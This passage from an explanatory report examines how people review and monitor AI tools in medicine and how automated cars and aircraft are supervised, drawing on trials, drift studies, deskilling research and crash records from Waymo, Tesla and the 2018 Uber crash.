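Several experiments have measured ways to help reviewers judge AI output. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning signal with 72 physicians trained in AI. Two other studies concern legal tasks. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested support for people who report illegal online content, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which is made without the defendant's participation.

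| Remedy | Compared with | Effect on score or accuracy (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Seeing the AI's answer first | −3.0 points (−7.6 to 1.7) | Everett and colleagues |
| Accuracy figures and a traffic light | The same advice without them | +7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) | Qazi and colleagues |
| "Evaluative" support | Conventional explanations | +28 points when the AI was wrong | *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* |
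| AI answers with citations | No AI | +5.3 points, in 26% less time | *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* |

The effects are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and comparison groups, and only some focused on cases where the AI was wrong.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer should protect people from being swayed by it, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier experiments found it reduces over-reliance. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it had no significant effect on physicians' overall scores, and physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first. But the AI was better than the average physician and its answers contained no planted errors, so following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence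 about whether deciding first protects physicians from bad advice.

When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the AI system, and these influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A second opinion from the AI is more useful if the AI gives it before seeing the physician's answer.

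In Qazi and colleagues' second trial, all the physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, with errors planted in three of the six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a colored light for each case. The trial tested these cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The case ratings were averaged from three other language models, so the signal was as much a second automated check as a psychological nudge. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, because different models can share the same weaknesses, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

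Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found in their analysis that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance. A confidence display can help a reviewer only if the confidence shown is usually lower when the AI is wrong, and the displays in those experiments presumably varied in how well they met this condition.

The evidence on explanations is also mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its answers. The 2026 result is an association across experiments, so it may reflect other features of the studies that used explanations. Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that reconciles some of these findings by showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the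 task alone.

The two legal studies fit this pattern. A citation takes a reviewer to the passage that supports or contradicts the AI's answer, so checking is quick. Evaluative support generally gives evidence for and against several options instead of defending one, so people can notice when the AI has chosen badly. However, the default-judgment study compared using the tool with using no AI, so it does not isolate the benefit of the citations.

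### Second readers and selective review

Adding a second reviewer can make results worse, depending on how the two reach a decision. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and two reviewers work independently, each catching 60% of its errors and wrongly overturning 2% of its correct outputs. If either reviewer can overturn the AI, together they catch 84% of its errors but overturn almost 4% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 4.6%, compared with 3.9% for one reviewer. If both must agree to overturn the AI, they catch only 36% of its errors but almost never overturn a correct output, and the final error rate is 3.2%.

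Real reviewers are less independent than this, especially if both have seen the same AI advice. If they always made the same mistakes, the second would catch none of the first's errors. The best rule also depends on how serious each kind of error is. A screening program concerned mainly with missed cancers may prefer to let either reader flag a case and then settle disagreements by discussion.

Another option is to have people review only the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI still errs in 5% of cases, but 80% of its errors are among the 20% of cases in which it is least confident. Its error rate is then 20% in that group and 1.25% in the rest. If one reviewer with the same d and w checks only the uncertain cases, the final error rate is 2.9%. That is lower than the 3.9% from checking every case, because the reviewer no longer overturns correct answers where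 errors are rare, and it takes a fifth of the work. Selective review can help even when the AI errs in only 1% of cases, since the same concentration of errors would give a final rate of about 0.9%.

The benefit of human review depends on how well the AI identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach a reliability target of 76%, while the other needed 29.6%. A hospital or agency that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more work.

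MASAI reserved a second radiologist for high-risk mammograms, which is a form of selective review, but its results do not show how much the selection contributed. In the pooled experiments, people and AI performed better together when they handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, but the 2026 analysis found the same association in more data.

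When people review only selected cases, errors remain in the cases nobody checks, and reviewers may also fail to correct errors in the cases they do check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both problems for the US food-assistance program. In the simulation, an AI flagged suspicious cases, and people reviewed either only those cases or those cases plus an ordinary check of unflagged ones. If reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, reviewing only flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary checks would raise the total to 27. If reviewers corrected only 60% of those errors, the totals fell to 17 and 24. Adding ordinary checks made the results less sensitive to errors the AI failed to flag, because those checks could still find them. Flagged cases received no further check, so any error the reviewer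 failed to correct remained.

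## How error rates change after an AI tool is introduced

After a hospital starts using an AI tool, the tool's error rate and the share of its errors that people catch can both change. Surgeons get faster and often safer with practice, but an AI tool has no single learning curve, because its users, the hospital and the model can each improve or get worse independently.

### Who or what is learning

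Users can learn when to trust a tool, but they may also start to rely on it too much. An institution can learn where to set the alarm threshold and how to get staff to respond. Penda Health, for example, coached its clinical officers to deal with red alerts.

The model may not learn from its cases. A surgeon gains experience with each operation, but a model with fixed parameters would handle the same patient the same way in its 500th case as in its first. When the developer releases an update, the model's errors can change suddenly. A new version may be more accurate overall and still fail for a group of patients for whom the old one worked well.

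A software fault recurs at every site that runs the same version, whereas a surgeon's bad habit endangers only that surgeon's patients. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's second sepsis model, so a single flaw in it could affect patients in all of them at once, though one correction could also fix the problem everywhere.

For these reasons, a good record is harder to interpret for software than for a surgeon. If a program handles 5,000 independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.06%, by the zero-failure formula given earlier. That limit applies to the version tested and may not hold for its replacement. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 cases a quarter and the developer releases a new version every quarter. After a year without a failure, the hospital could claim a limit of 0.015% from all 20,000 cases only by assuming that the four versions were equally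 reliable.

The cases must also resemble those the program will process elsewhere. A fault that occurs only with one brand of scanner will not appear in 5,000 cases from a hospital that doesn't use that brand.

A developer can test a new version of the software on thousands of stored cases before releasing it, which surgeons can't do with a new technique. But the test is fair only if the developer did not use the same cases to build the update, and it can't show how clinicians will react to the new output.

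### Drift in models that nobody had changed

A model's accuracy can also change without an update because patients, equipment or clinical practice have changed, which is called drift. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models with fixed parameters and decision thresholds for 18 to 24 months at a large health care organization.

| What the model predicts | AUC before use | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before use | Later |
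|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope compares the spread of predicted risks with that of actual risks. It is 1 if the spreads match and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme.

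Calibration worsened first. In the first six months, the sepsis model's slope had already fallen to 0.86, although its AUC had hardly moved. Its later slope of 0.69 and intercept of −0.41, read as a single line, give

log-odds of actual risk = −0.41 + 0.69 × log-odds of predicted risk

A patient with a predicted risk of 80% would then have an actual risk of about 63%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have an actual risk of about 8%. Errors of this size matter wherever staff act once a score passes a fixed threshold.

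Changes in patient demographics explained little of the decline. Calibration worsened mainly when more of the model's inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or arrived late. This is an association in four anonymous systems at one organization, so other hospitals may have different problems. The drop between testing and the first months of use may also partly reflect differences between test data and real use, but most of the sepsis model's decline in AUC came later.

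Successful treatment can make a model appear to have drifted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and staff prevent this in ten of them. Only 20 deteriorate, so the measured positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20% even though the model is as good as before. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) examines ways to separate the effect of treatment from drift. In Kopanitsa's data, treatment is unlikely to be the main explanation for the change in the sepsis model's performance, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed between 6.4% and 7.0%.

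It is unclear how common drift is in medicine. Vela and colleagues found that performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. However, the pairs came from several fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against treating the figure as an estimate for medical tools.

### An outdated threshold in London

A model's threshold for flagging patients can be wrong even if the model still ranks them well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites in 2023. The AI read 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. The researchers had chosen its threshold using images from around 2016.

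The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the AI's threshold, which removed a large share of its false alarms and lowered its recall rates to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The model was the same, and its AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

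A higher threshold also risks missing more cancers. The pilot included only 73 women with cancers found at screening, too few to measure this risk with any precision.

Equipment may have been part of the problem. In older data from five UK screening services, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The two groups of women may also have differed, but an AI may make different errors after a hospital replaces its scanners.

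### Whether doctors lose skill

Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on a machine. It has long been a concern with airline pilots' manual flying. In medicine, it would endanger patients whenever the AI was unavailable. It could also weaken human oversight, because a less skilled reviewer is likely to catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

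The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

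The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

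Budzyń and colleagues attribute the higher caseload mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether the doctors were rushing.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, more than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% before the software was introduced. In an earlier randomized trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%. That increase would have brought 28.4% up to about 34%, so detection was lower than expected both with and without AI. A busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas could explain this pattern. Doctors could also have become less attentive whether or not they were using AI, with the software making up only part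 of the loss.

Chance may also have contributed, because unusually high rates tend to move back toward the average even if nobody's skill has changed. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, showed no sign of a decline, but these were too rare to rule one out.

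A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
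|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final unaided results were about the same as at the start.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Polish confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the Norwegian one.

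The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian trial left out small polyps, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. The AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results even while it was on, so these doctors may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

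Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, a coauthor of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies were needed and that deskilling had no established remedy.

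Even less is known about doctors who train with AI from the start and may never learn to work without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of five randomized trials, identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

The benefit of AI may also wear off during a single day. *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION* (2026) covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers suspect that repeated alerts tire doctors. The steady rate without AI is also weak evidence that fatigue does not explain the Polish result, though a long day is different from months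 of heavier work.

### How a hospital can monitor a tool

Monitoring starts before the tool affects any patient. The hospital first tests the tool on its own past cases, since published accuracy may not hold for its patients and scanners. It then runs the tool silently on current patients, hiding the output from clinicians, as in the London pilot. This reveals missing inputs and unsuitable thresholds before they can harm patients.

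Once clinicians can see the output, the hospital can track it on control charts, which separate real changes from chance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes earlier systems that used CUSUM charts, which plot running totals and are also used in surgery. A simpler chart plots the share of patients flagged each week. If a program normally recalls 5% of women and a clinic screens 500 a week, the standard error of the weekly rate is about 1 percentage point. A common rule is to investigate any week when the rate is more than three standard errors from normal, which here includes any recall rate above 7.9%. The initial rates in London would probably have exceeded this limit within a week.

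Such a chart shows that something has changed, but not whether the tool has become less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires the true diagnoses, which took up to two weeks to arrive for Kopanitsa's sepsis model and up to eight weeks for the outpatient model. In screening, a missed cancer may not be found for years. Kopanitsa therefore recommends also watching for missing and late inputs, which can be seen immediately.

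Rare errors are the hardest to monitor. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a clinic would need about 290 cancers before the change and 290 after it to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, the clinic would have to screen about 36,000 women in each period, which would take about 70 weeks at 500 women a week.

If the AI works alone, the hospital also loses the routine comparison with a radiologist's reading. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. If they read 1,500 out of 20,000 and find no mistakes, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.2%, so as many as 40 abnormal X-rays could still be among the 20,000.

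A chart is useful only if someone acts on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two thresholds in advance, one that triggers an investigation and one that suspends the tool. It also advises hospitals to record which version is running, be able to restore the previous one, and find the cause of a problem before retraining the model. The thresholds can't be too tight, because every chart produces false alarms. With the three-standard-error rule, a stable process triggers a false alarm about once in 370 weeks, so a hospital with 20 independent charts would have one every four or five months.

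The hospital also has to name the person who can switch the tool off. Marcus Schabacker, the president of ECRI, told a conference on November 18, 2026, that health systems should do this before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management. A bedside clinician may need to override a single output, while another person decides whether to suspend the tool across a unit and when it is safe to restart. Schabacker also wants hospitals to audit the human check, because they can't tell from a rule that a clinician must look at every X-ray how many errors those clinicians catch.

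### Monitoring across hospitals

Combining data from many clinics would reveal rare errors sooner. Seventy clinics of the size described above could collect as much data in about a week as one collects in 70 weeks. Their scanners and patients would also differ, so they could find faults that one clinic alone would not encounter.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the United States has no central system for monitoring medical AI devices in use, although the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 of them. ECRI's monitoring project for the FDA is meant to help fill this gap. Schabacker announced the project in November without naming any participating hospitals or giving the contract's value. It has produced no results yet, and its usefulness will depend on whether hospitals record the software version and the eventual diagnosis as well as the AI's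 output.

### Approving updates in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, a company can instead ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of the intended changes, such as retraining the model to work with a new scanner
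- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control those risks

The company can then release updates that follow the plan without another submission. A change outside the plan may still need its own review.

Such a plan lets developers correct drift faster and stops them from choosing a lenient test after seeing how an update performs. But the FDA's prior approval doesn't make a weak test stronger. With 200 cancers in the test set, a sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a version that misses three more cancers per 100 could pass by luck. Running the old and new versions on the same images gives a more precise comparison. Hospitals may also have to repeat their silent running, because a threshold that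 suited the old version may not suit the new one.

Such tests are harder to specify for generative AI, which can produce free text on almost any medical question. A device built on another company's language model may also change when that company replaces the model. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, health care providers and manufacturers had responded with hundreds of comments.

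## Crash and accident records of automated driving and flight

Few hospitals know how often their AI tools fail. Failures of automated cars and aircraft are much better documented, because crashes are hard to overlook and someone usually counts the miles or flights. Crash records also show what happens when a person has only seconds to correct a machine, a time limit that doctors reading scans rarely face.

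### Two ways to supervise a car

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches and takes over if it makes a mistake. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page states that the features require active supervision and don't make the car autonomous. Waymo's driverless taxis can request help from a remote worker in unusual situations, but they have to handle emergencies, such as an imminent collision, on their own.

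Engineers classify FSD as Level 2 and Waymo as Level 4, on a scale for cars that doesn't match the ones for surgical robots. A crash rate for FSD measures the software and the driver together, while one for Waymo measures mostly the software.

### Waymo's crash data

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson limits, which account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as known.

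| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes (88 instead of 169), probably because the car in front can do little to prevent them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types across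 all driverless companies with that of human drivers. Its results are consistent with these findings, but it had no mileage data and so could not estimate crash rates.

Waymo wrote the analysis, but federal law requires it to report the crashes, and anyone can download the data. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies had to report even trivial contacts, but human drivers often don't report damage as minor as a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the reports from all companies met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

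Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. The result for cyclists was inconclusive because there were only three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer than with human drivers to 3.7 times as many.

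The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo's figures imply 90% fewer injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer. Much of the gap comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues'. Waymo raises its benchmark to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The same correction would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, it makes the two benchmarks nearly equal. In San Francisco, most of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

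Weighting by area is reasonable because the wider urban region includes quiet suburbs. But even with a San Francisco benchmark of 1.9, human drivers would have had about 625 injury crashes over Waymo's total mileage, and the overall reduction would still be 71%.

Some of the benefit comes from having fewer people to injure, since nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues analyzed were empty. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data don't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Both analyses exclude freeways.

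Crash counts can also miss dangerous behavior. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents took place after the fix, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Waymo had reported no collisions from this fault, so it would not show up in any of the rates above.

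### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. The FSD figure comes from 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, chance is a minor concern, but the comparison itself may be unfair. In a June 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators listed several problems, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation:

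- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other drivers' crashes if a vehicle had to be towed, which includes many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.
- Its automatic reports can miss a crash that destroys the car's data connection.

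All four would make FSD look safer than it is. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman concludes that none of Tesla's claims of fewer collisions hold up to scrutiny. These figures can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving.

Even a fair comparison would not show how well FSD drives alone, because drivers prevent some of its crashes. Carrier Management (2026) reported that seven former Tesla employees who labeled video from its cars told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their work may have exposed them to an unusual number of failures, but they also saw near misses, which collision statistics leave out. Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes.

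Tesla's driverless taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. It had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the taxis had driven 800,000 miles and calculated that they crashed four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the benchmark.

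These multiples depend heavily on which crashes count. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers in Austin would have about 2.8 police-reported crashes in 800,000 miles. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to be reported to police, it had about three, which is about the same as human drivers. If all 14 were, its rate was five times as high. The true multiple is probably in between, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage in June 2025. The safety monitors may also have prevented crashes that a driverless car would have had.

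Tesla initially redacted its descriptions of these crashes. It later released 17 of them, and most of those crashes were not the software's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of service with Tesla's new Cybercab model, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

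Tesla and Waymo cannot be ranked by their published crash rates. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, while 58% of the FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were on highways (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). The companies also define crashes differently, and NHTSA does not require either to disclose its mileage.

### How many miles show a low death rate

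Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula given earlier, a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

A fleet that has had some deaths needs to drive much farther to demonstrate its safety than one that has had none. Estimating its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the death rate of human drivers, those would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, or 40 times Waymo's total.

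A larger improvement is easier to detect. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. If Waymo's true rate is 80% lower, it would have an 82% chance of being involved in no more than two fatal crashes over about 330 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 7.2 over that distance, so the difference would be statistically significant. At its current pace, Waymo could drive that far soon.

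Waymo says it has driven too few miles so far to test for a difference in deaths. Such a test would have to count crashes that Waymo did not cause, since the human figure includes them. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). With only six deaths expected, one such death would change the comparison substantially.

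All these calculations also treat Waymo's many software versions as equally safe.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Test drivers paid to supervise self-driving cars can fail to watch the road. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

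Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognized the danger, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response so that the car would not brake for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

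Rafaela Vasquez, alone in the driver's seat, was supposed to compensate for these weaknesses. Vasquez had a television show streaming on a phone, looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before impact. The car was traveling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 meters from Herzberg when the software first detected her. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would need less than 60 meters to stop from that speed. In the dark, a person would have seen her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

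The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one months before the crash. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom checked the footage.

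Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was only playing in the background and that Vasquez had been reading work messages. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### How long drivers take to regain control

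Uber's car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in most experiments have an easier task, because an alarm tells them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average response time of 2.7 seconds. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 80 meters in that time. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, and drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower.

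Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Drivers may also need time to steer steadily again after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, this took 35 to 40 seconds.

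Drivers who trust an automated car may fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Some had expected the car to act. Eye-tracking cameras, which many cars use to monitor attention, would not have detected this mistake.

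### What accompanies aviation's low accident rate

Pilots also supervise automation, and airline accidents are very rare. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Five safeguards are particularly relevant to AI:

- **Certification:** Regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, and no single failure may have that effect. Nobody can prove such a rate by testing, because it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore have to analyze how each part could fail and what would happen next.
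- **Type training:** Pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft, and airlines regularly test them in simulators on emergencies.
- **Two pilots:** One flies while the other monitors, and each is expected to speak up about the other's mistakes.
- **Reporting:** Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents. In the United States, crews can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if they do.
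- **Independent investigation:** The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, so it can criticize the FAA's decisions. Its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign legal blame.

It is unclear how much each safeguard contributes, because countries adopted them alongside better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

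Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how these safeguards can fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was dangerously high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

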